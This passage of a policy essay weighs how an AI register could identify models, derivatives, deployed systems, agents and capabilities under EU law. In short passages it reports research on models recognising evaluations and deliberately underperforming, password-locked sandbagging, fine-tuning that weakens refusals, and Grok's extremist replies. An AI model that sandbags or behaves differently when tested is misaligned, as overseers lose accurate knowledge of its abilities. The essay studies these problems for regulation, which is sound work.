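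Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a management scholar responding to the April draft, would keep the compute threshold but also require every modifier to do a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the scan revealed a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but training on hate speech would not. They also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications.

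This would catch the most obvious bad cases with little effort, but it relies on modifiers to foresee problems and report them against their own interest. According to Turner and colleagues, experts surveyed before Betley's results were published found them highly unexpected. A scan of the training data would probably have flagged the insecure code, but for the wrong reason, and it would have passed the harmless datasets that weakened refusals in Qi's experiments. Rerunning the original model's safety tests would be more reliable, and a register could require the modifier to report any change in the results.

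### How many derivatives are there?

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, passed two million public models in 2025 and has kept growing. Nobody knows exactly how many are derivatives, because uploaders choose whether to name a parent model. Alibaba said in September 2025 that its Qwen models alone had more than 170,000 derivatives, well above the total number of registrations made under REACH in 18 years.

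The amount of work would depend on what each entry required. If a short record took 15 minutes, registering the Qwen derivatives would take 42,500 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. If a full entry with test results took 20 hours, it would take 3.4 million hours, or about 2,000 people working for a year. Officials would then have to read the entries. At ECHA's recent pace of about 2,000 file reviews a year, reviewing each Qwen derivative once would take 85 years.

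Most of this effort would be wasted. Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk (2024) found that over 70 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while 1 per cent accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. If Qwen derivatives follow the same pattern, about 1,700 of them account for nearly all downloads. A register could require entries only for models above a certain number of downloads. It would miss a dangerous model that only a few people wanted, but those people would be unlikely to register it under any rule.

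Download counts also don't cover models that companies fine-tune privately, either on their own computers or through a developer's paid service. A developer that hosts such a service knows how many models have been fine-tuned through it and could report the total.

Collecting lineage would take less work than collecting full entries. Hugging Face already has a field for the parent model and another for whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. An agency could import this data automatically, but should not trust it much. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that documentation tends to get shorter and more automated further down the family tree. Licences also often depart from what the parent model's licence allows.

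### Merging, compression and distillation

Developers can merge existing models by averaging their weights, without any training. A fine-tuned model usually has one parent, but a merged model has at least two, so a register needs to allow several parents per entry and record lineage as a network rather than a tree.

A registry also needs a rule for adding up the compute of merged models. The European Commission says a merged model's total should include the compute used to train all the weights that went into it. Merging two models that were trained separately with 6×10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model that counts as 1.2×10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, even though the merging itself took almost no computation. But most merges combine fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and counting that base's compute twice would make little sense.

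It is less clear whether the person who merged the models becomes a provider, because the guidelines do not specify whether "the compute used for the modification" includes the training of the second model. If it means only the averaging, the person would never become a provider, and nobody would be responsible for the combination. Including the training would nearly always make them a provider when the models are of similar size, which would give a hobbyist the duties of a large laboratory.

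Compression creates the opposite problem because it produces many copies that mostly behave like the original. Officials can't use a compute test to assess rounding weights to lower precision, since rounding involves no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how behaviour changes at 8, 6 and 4 bits and setting limits based on the results. Until somebody does this, it seems sensible to list compressed copies under the original entry, along with their precision.

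The precision of a model's weights matters for safety in at least one case. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous or private information. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with certain unlearning methods retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average, and that rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 per cent. If the original model's entry listed the unlearning as successful, that could be wrong for the 4-bit version that people run on their laptops.

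Distillation is the hardest of the three because the student may share no weights with its teacher. The Commission's approach also depends on who does the distilling. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use while developing a single model, so a laboratory's small model could arguably share an entry with the large model it was distilled from. If another company distils the same teacher, Hacker and Holweg would treat the student as a new model, which seems right.

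The student may still stay below every threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, its compute total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The total includes the compute used to generate the student's training examples, including those the developer discarded, but only if the examples are not public. If the guidelines are read literally, a company could lower the student's total by publishing the dataset.

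A fine-tuned model can get much of its ability from a model other than its base. DeepSeek made one of its distilled models by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them produced with DeepSeek's R1. The distilled model scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition on which R1 had scored 80. A record of where its weights came from would list Qwen as the only parent, although its reasoning skill came largely from R1.

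Hacker and Holweg suggest presuming that a distilled model has the capabilities of its teacher's class unless evidence shows otherwise. This would prevent a developer from avoiding the rules because distillation is cheap. But officials could apply the presumption only if they knew which model was the teacher, so the registration form would need a field for the teacher as well as for the parent weights. Some developers would leave it blank, especially those who had trained on a rival's outputs in breach of its terms of service.

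## Should the entry be the deployed system?

Fine-tuning, merging and most other ways of modifying a model produce new weights. But a company can also make its product behave very differently without touching the weights, by changing the model's instructions, tools or filters. A register of models would not record that change. This is the main argument for registering deployed systems instead, since they are what people use.

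### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the replies off that afternoon and apologised on 12 July. By its account, a software update on the night of 7 July had unintentionally restored some old instructions. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and Grok had then echoed extremist posts. The instructions were live for about 16 hours, and xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

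xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May, when an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July, many people therefore blamed a line in the published text that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, whereas xAI blamed the restored instructions. Outsiders could not establish which text had been running, and they still have only xAI's word for it.

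An entry for Grok's weights would have stayed accurate all day. An entry for the system would have helped investigators only if it included a dated record of the instructions. Software would have had to make that record, because xAI did not know it had restored the old text.

Instructions were also central to the AlienChat case. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the language model they had rented could produce sexual content anyway. The court looked at how the developers had rewritten the instructions and set the safety limits, and concluded that they had deliberately encouraged such content.

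### GPT-5 at its launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as a combination of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the answer needed tools, and whether the user had asked ChatGPT to think hard. Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on signals such as when users switched models manually.

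GPT-5's router broke for part of the launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Nothing suggests that the models behind the router had changed.

GPT-5 contains more than one model, so two people could ask similar questions and get answers from different models. The differences can matter for safety. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards under the company's own rules. A single entry for GPT-5 would suit a customer looking up a name, but an investigator tracing a dangerous answer would need both a list of the product's models in the entry and OpenAI's record of which one had answered.

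### Where does the model end?

To register systems, officials need to know what belongs to one. Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, based on a 2024 description by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI laws have borrowed. They read that description as setting three tests for whether a component is part of the model: whether the system needs it to produce answers, whether training changes its parameters, and whether those parameters normally stay fixed after release. Grok's instructions and the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, both fail these tests.

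The definition is harder to apply to routers, because a trained router can be part of the model in one product and outside it in another. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a small trained component sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Sun and colleagues count all of this as one model because the parts are not designed to work separately. GPT-5's fast and reasoning models could work separately, so they would count as two models, and the router between them would be another part of the system.

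The boundary between models and systems is disputed partly because the meaning of "model" has changed. In 2019 the OECD used the word for a representation of the outside world that a system uses, and had a separate term for the logic that turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two in its diagrams but kept most of the old definition in its text. By 2024 its explanatory memorandum used "model" in several senses. Sun and colleagues point out that the ambiguity matters little in technical discussions but causes problems in the EU's AI Act, which gives different duties to model providers and system providers.

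Companies have not labelled their documentation consistently either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that are part of the product rather than the model. A safety result for a model tested with its filters may not hold for a customer who gets the model without them, so an entry should state which combination the developer tested.

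Companies can also gain from how a system's boundaries are drawn. Clearview AI sells face recognition based on billions of photographs from the internet. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faces but left the company free to sell the matching algorithm separately. European regulators objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to turning them into searchable data.

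Sun and colleagues leave open whether some things, including an agent's tools and the documents a model searches, are part of the system. They are also inconsistent about standing instructions, which they describe in one passage as a possible core component of a system but in a summary table as not a component. A register could avoid most of these ambiguities by asking the provider to record everything it controls that affects the output, even if some of it falls outside the system.

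### What is a "substantial modification"?

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, since whether a changed system counts as new does not depend on which component changed. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The system counts as new and needs another assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

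The Act's preamble is slightly stricter than its definition, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. The test is partly circular under either wording, because a provider has to find out whether a change affects compliance before it knows whether it must reassess it.

CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it staff performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

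- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings menu that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

A register of weights would record only the retraining and the replacement. But a new cut-off could easily have the largest effect on who gets an interview, and it involves no new code or training data.

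Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider planned. The Act allows systems to go on learning after release, as long as the provider has assessed and documented the changes in advance. A hospital supplier could plan to retrain its system every night and set a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. That seems a sensible way to avoid hundreds of assessments a year. A plan that just allowed "improvements to the model" would defeat the purpose of the rule. CERRE reads the law as requiring changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define its scope. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outsider may not see an overly broad plan until something goes wrong.

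A provider also has a good deal of control over its system's intended purpose, because the Act determines this from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that control for general-purpose products. Under the draft, a chatbot would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them. If the final version keeps this approach, unplanned changes to a general chatbot's instructions could count as substantial modifications, which legislators probably did not intend.

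The rule works least well when systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the alarms that warn of a patient's decline. In a planned update, the first system's supplier recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work worse, because their supplier tested them with the old risk scores. Nobody has made a substantial modification, so a register would show three unchanged systems. Officials could at least find the connection if each system's entry named the other systems it takes data from.

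### Ferrario's criterion

The Act's rule concerns one system before and after a change. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has no rule for deciding whether two systems are the same at a given time. EU law does have such rules for some other products. The maker of a medicine can skip certain trials if the product is "essentially similar" to an authorised one, and the maker of a medical device can use clinical data from an equivalent device. But those rules apply to whole products and give little guidance on an AI component inside one. Stand-alone recruitment and credit-scoring systems have no product law of their own.

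Officials would need such a rule to decide whether a fault in one system should lead to the recall of another. They would also need it when several resellers offer one system under different names. The Act treats a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system as the system's provider, so identical software could have several entries with nothing to show that they match.

Ferrario would fill this gap with his test, under which two systems, or one system at two different times, count as the same if they have the same function, requirements and level of performance. He calls the requirements a "trustworthiness profile", meaning documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanations. The "trustworthiness level" is a single overall measure of how well the system meets them. The Act already covers function through its rules on intended purpose, and the profile through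 its requirements for high-risk systems, but it has no overall measure of level.

In the hospital case, Ferrario concludes that the triage system has probably become a new one. The provider added fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, which changed the profile, and the nightly retraining probably lowered the level. The result would be different if the provider had planned these changes and the measure of level allowed for the loss of accuracy. The conclusion about the level is a little odd, because accuracy stays stable in Ferrario's description, but the change of profile alone is enough to support the verdict.

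The criterion does less to settle the airport dispute. If both profiles include a commitment on speed, the faster system A has a higher level than B, and the vendor is right that they are different. If neither profile includes speed, A and B are the same, and the authorities are right. The two sides would then argue about whether speed belongs in the profile instead of whether the systems are the same. That is a better question to argue about, because officials can settle it in the tender documents before anyone bids. But if the vendor writes the profile, it can make its products different by adding a commitment that only one of them meets.

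### Does every drop in accuracy create a new system?

Almost any retraining shifts performance a little, so Ferrario divides the possible performance scores into a few broad levels, or "plateaus", such as high, medium and low. Small changes within a plateau do not matter, and a provider should consider a new assessment when the system crosses into another plateau.

Because the boundaries are fixed, small drops can't add up unnoticed, as they could if a rule compared each version only with the previous one.

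Plateaus also have drawbacks. Suppose a provider averages scores for accuracy and fairness, each out of 100, and counts 85 or more as high. A system that scores 90 on both could rise to 98 for accuracy and fall to 74 for fairness, and its average of 86 would still be high. A provider could prevent this by setting a minimum for each score, which Ferrario's method allows. But he leaves the weightings and boundaries to whoever designs the measure and asks only that they declare and justify them. A system could also be rated high in January, medium in March and high again in May. The January and May versions would then be the same system, and the March version a different one.

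A more serious problem for a register is that the criterion ignores how a system works inside. Two rival companies could build triage systems on unrelated base models, make the same commitments and reach the same level. Their products would count as the same system, although officials could learn nothing about one from a hidden fault in the other. Conversely, if the triage supplier's software contains a fault, all twelve hospitals need a warning, including any whose copy has since dropped to a lower level and so counts as a different system. Ferrario's criterion helps decide whether one product is an adequate substitute for another, but for a recall, officials need to know which model and software each product contains.

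The EU has since taken a small step towards a rule for comparing systems. The preamble to its July 2026 amendment says that the exemption for older high-risk systems covers every unit of the same "type and model" as long as the design does not change, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling others afterwards. This works well for lifts, which have model numbers, but the preamble does not explain what makes two pieces of software the same type and model, or whether a separately configured installation counts as another unit.

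The amendment also makes Ferrario's proposal harder to carry out. He expected the Commission to issue a standard template for monitoring systems after release, which could have made levels comparable across providers. The template will now be voluntary, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it.

### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Sun and colleagues classify them as systems because they combine a model with components such as memory and tools. An entry for an agent product would therefore work much like an entry for a chatbot, except that the agent's purpose is harder to define. CERRE points out that an office agent with a broad goal might start screening job applicants even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody made that choice.

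Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, should have identifiers as well as the product, so that others can look up information about them. Instance identifiers would be most useful when an agent deals with strangers. If an agent places fraudulent orders with a shop, the shop will want to know who was running it and may not care much which product it was.

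Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a scheme with four parts:

- a fingerprint of the agent's model;
- a record of how the agent normally behaves;
- an identifier derived from a cryptographic key, which the agent can prove is its own by signing messages;
- a signed, time-limited authorisation from a responsible person.

No central office would issue the identifiers. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that people can copy and retire "at machine speed" on platforms that do not trust one another.

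They also assume that an attacker can create valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so an identifier alone proves only that somebody holds a key. Two copies of an agent could share one key, and one agent could use hundreds. The authorisation is more useful because it can be traced to a person. The behavioural record is meant to reveal when somebody has secretly swapped the model, but this may be hard to do reliably, since Richardeau and colleagues' method missed most of the configurations not on file.

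The number of agents is a further reason not to put them all in a government database. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes ordinary service accounts and access tokens, so the ratio for AI agents alone must be lower. But at 80 to 1, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 80,000 identities. Registering each one once, at 15 minutes each, would take about twelve people a year, and many of the identities would no longer exist by the time anyone read their entries.

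It would be better for companies to issue identifiers to their own agents and include the product's registration number in each one. Some of the technology for this exists. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a protocol that Google published in 2025, in which each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists its abilities and how other agents can authenticate themselves. The registration number could be added to that file. However, agents' owners write the cards, so a shop would still need a way to check that the number was genuine. A US government cybersecurity centre began a project on agent identity in 2026, which may lead to a common standard.

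### Frequent updates

The strongest objection to registering systems is the administrative burden. If every change to a system's instructions required a new entry, 25 products whose instructions changed daily would generate about 9,000 entries a year, roughly as many as the updates ECHA receives for the whole European chemical register. Providers also test new versions on only some users, so a product may have several current versions at once.

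CERRE recommends that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the supporters of the series that included CERRE's paper, have an interest in that conclusion. But the argument is sound, because a provider that needs a new assessment to fix a biased ranking may put off fixing it. When a change does require a new assessment, it may take less work than it sounds, because under the Commission's general guide to product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change has not affected.

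Many small updates could add up to a large change. CERRE suggests authorities could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would prevent the most obvious form of evasion, as long as the check compares the current system with the one the provider originally assessed.

Grok's faulty instructions lasted less than a day, so periodic checks would not have helped, nor would the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues proposed for a model registry. For incidents like this, providers could keep an automatic log of the instructions, filter settings and model versions in use at any moment, and give officials the relevant part when something goes wrong. This would cost little, because software companies already keep similar records to find their own mistakes. To make the log hard to rewrite afterwards, a provider could send the registry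 a hash of it every day. A company could still falsify the log before sending the hash, but it would have to do so before it knew which records an investigator would want.

The register itself would then need a new entry only for a new product or a substantial modification, and officials could still find out what a system was running at a given time. They would have no such record for a system that somebody runs at home on downloaded open weights, because no company operates it and the user is unlikely to register it.

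## Could a register list capabilities instead?

Officials can download open weights and test what they do, whoever is running them. A register organised around capabilities could cover a model even if officials didn't know who made it, which base model it came from or what product it was part of.

A register could use capabilities as entries or as triggers. With capability entries, a capability such as "can guide a novice through making a known nerve agent" would get its own registration number, and any model that passed the test for it would fall under that entry. With capability triggers, each model would have its own entry, which the developer would have to file only if the model had a specified capability, and the filing would include the test result. No government seems to use capability entries for AI, but EU law and developers' own safety policies already contain triggers.

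### "High-impact capabilities" in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest model duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act calls for evaluating them with technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is legally only a shortcut, since a model that passes it is presumed to have these capabilities.

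The provider can try to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission, the provider has the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The strict duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

The rule is weaker for a capable model that took little compute. If such a model matches the most advanced ones, it legally has high-impact capabilities and the duties apply to its provider. But in the guidelines, only compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify, because the Commission had not adopted any benchmark for this purpose. The Commission does not seem to treat adopting one as urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February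 that it would prioritise a review of the compute threshold and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

Training compute has meanwhile become a worse proxy for capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, so some of the most capable models may fall outside both laws. Anthropic has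 recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. A lower threshold would help only until algorithms improve further.

The Commission keeps compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because it doubts that anyone can write a good list of capabilities. It considered using such a list to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but judged a precise one "not feasible". Its test is instead whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text. It then considers capabilities to correct obvious mistakes, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose.

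### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies use capability triggers to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says that companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough protection. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a company can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

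Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a threshold in almost the same words. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the safeguards for that threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out.

That was a sensible way for a company to choose its own precautions, but it is harder to write into a statute because "not ruled out" depends on how thoroughly the company tested. A developer that ran few tests could truthfully report that it had found nothing.

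### How far does a score move?

A capability test measures a model together with its tools, its instructions and the computation it may use while answering, and all of these can change the result.

In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent. The organisers' target for their main prize was 85 per cent, so the same model would have fallen below a threshold set there in the first run and above it in the second. Google similarly reported in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 45.8 per cent when it could search the web and run code.

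Even the layout of a question can affect a model's score. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing details such as spacing and punctuation shifted a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This is an extreme result from a small, old model, and current models are probably less sensitive to layout.

Officials could set the tools, instructions and budget in advance. That would make results repeatable, but a user with better tools or more money might get much more out of a model than its entry suggested.

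Combining several tests makes a score less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests this for the EU's legal test. The study, part of the Commission research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, takes benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming and uses a statistical method called principal components analysis to find the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. A model whose combined score passed a threshold would count as having high-impact capabilities.

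Such a test would need regular replacement, because scores on a benchmark eventually approach the maximum. On MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to about 90 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A legitimate score can't go much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Once most new models score near that limit, they all "match" the most advanced one on that test, however much they differ on harder work. But each switch to a new benchmark could move some models across the threshold even though the models hadn't changed.

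The error range on capability scores is also wide compared with the gaps between models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on the research group's combined index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence which side of it Gemini 3 Pro was on. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 are 4.7 points apart, which is less than the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval.

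Compute figures are estimates too, so imprecision alone is a weak reason to reject a capability trigger. The larger difficulty is that a developer chooses how hard to try to get a high score from its model in a test, and has a reason not to try very hard if a high score brings legal duties.

### Models that recognise a test

The model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

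A model that recognises a capability test may not try its best, which would distort its score. Alexander Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems and let it read a document saying that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The set-up was artificial, but a published legal threshold would give later models much the same information.

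Fine-tuning can expose some hidden abilities. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability. An official checking a developer's result this way would need permission to fine-tune the model, which ordinary customers of a private model may not have.

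Newer models seem to be getting better at spotting tests. In December 2026 Anthropic compared four current Claude models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the largest, Fable 5.2, did best with 2.67, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, did worst with 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

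### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November 2026 that avoids some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

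log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model's log-perplexity, also called its loss, is lower when the model predicts better. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half, and 1.39 for one that gave each a probability of one quarter.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

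Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is a single number, it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Some evidence also suggests that it tracks ability. Du (2024) found that models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. But those models shared an architecture, a body of text and a way of splitting it into tokens, whereas models from rival companies do not.

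Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning after pre-training. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The losses below are OpenAI's, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, as 机器之心 reports them.

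| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A register that required an entry for any model with a loss below 0.89 would have listed GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Trends in loss and capability have also differed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but the rise in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

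Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A developer could change how it ends pre-training, or use a slightly different training objective, so that the loss looked worse while the finished product was just as good. This would cost almost nothing, because no customer pays for low loss. But a company could lower a general capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

That argument is convincing for general ability but less so for dangerous skills. Few customers pay for help with nerve agents, so a developer could suppress that skill without losing sales. Everyone would be better off if the skill stayed suppressed, but if the weights are open, someone else might restore it by fine-tuning.

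Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to prefer another measure, though that motive does not weaken an objection based on OpenAI's own figures. Regulators could fix the token problem by dividing the loss by the number of characters and making every company use the same secret test passages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds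 that differences in training data also affect the scores, which is harder to correct.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. The objection matters less for a register, because a duty to register is much milder than a limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these could be fields in a model's entry, and loss belongs in the entry for its base model.

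### What only a capability test would catch

Suppose a small company distils a leading model into a student model that can plan serious cyberattacks. Comparing weights would not link the student to the original model, the product name is new, and neither the student's compute nor its developer's revenue reaches any threshold. A register based on any of the other units could miss the student, but testing its answers might reveal the capability.

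The same goes for a dangerous merge of two harmless models, or for a 4-bit copy that recovers knowledge its developer had tried to remove. A capability entry, like a ban on a whole chemical class, also covers things nobody has made yet. If officials found a way to defend against a kind of attack, they could send one notice to everybody whose model was listed as capable of that attack.

Somebody still has to run the tests. If a basic screening cost $100 per model, testing two million public models would cost $200 million. Testing only the most downloaded 1 per cent would cost $2 million, and officials could reserve trials with human novices for the few models that did worryingly well in the screening. This would work for open models, but a company could keep a private model hidden until release, so the law would have to require the company to do the first round of testing itself.

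### Equal scores, different models

Grouping models by capability puts unrelated ones together. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. An entry for "175 or above" would contain both, along with Fable 5.2 and three unreleased Anthropic models. It would leave out Fable 5.1, which scores 174.6.

If a researcher then found a phrase that switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards, the entry would be nearly useless. The phrase might well work on Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to work on OpenAI's Astra, and OpenAI could not repair Anthropic's model. A narrower entry for one dangerous skill would have the same problem, because two models can acquire the skill from different data and need different remedies. A company can put a filter in front of a model on its own servers, but not in front of copies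 that people have already downloaded.

An entry could also need updating even if the model had not changed. If a programmer published better software for running AI agents, a model that failed a hacking test in March might pass it in June with the same weights. The model's developer might not know this, or might no longer exist.

The EU's test can also change a model's status in the opposite direction. High-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the standard to rise as those models improve. A model could therefore stop counting as high-impact because its competitors had improved. This is reasonable if officials only want to track the most advanced models, but a model that can help a novice make a weapon is no safer once a better one exists. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but the number of registered models would grow every year.

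These objections are much weaker against a capability trigger. A model that newly passes a test would get its own entry, or a new result in its existing one, and the entry would still name its maker and parent models. Each result would need a date and a note of the tools, instructions and computation used, so that a later tester could tell whether the model had changed or only the test conditions had. The law would also have to specify who repeats the test when better tools appear. The provider can retest a model on its own servers, but the agency would probably have to retest abandoned open weights.

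## How far does the comparison with chemicals hold, and what register design would it support?

A capability test result is only useful if officials can identify the model tested, the models made from that model, and the products that contain any of them. An AI register therefore needs several kinds of linked records. Chemical regulators already keep such records, and a few writers have suggested borrowing from chemical regulation, though mostly for reasons other than tracing test results.

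### Published comparisons

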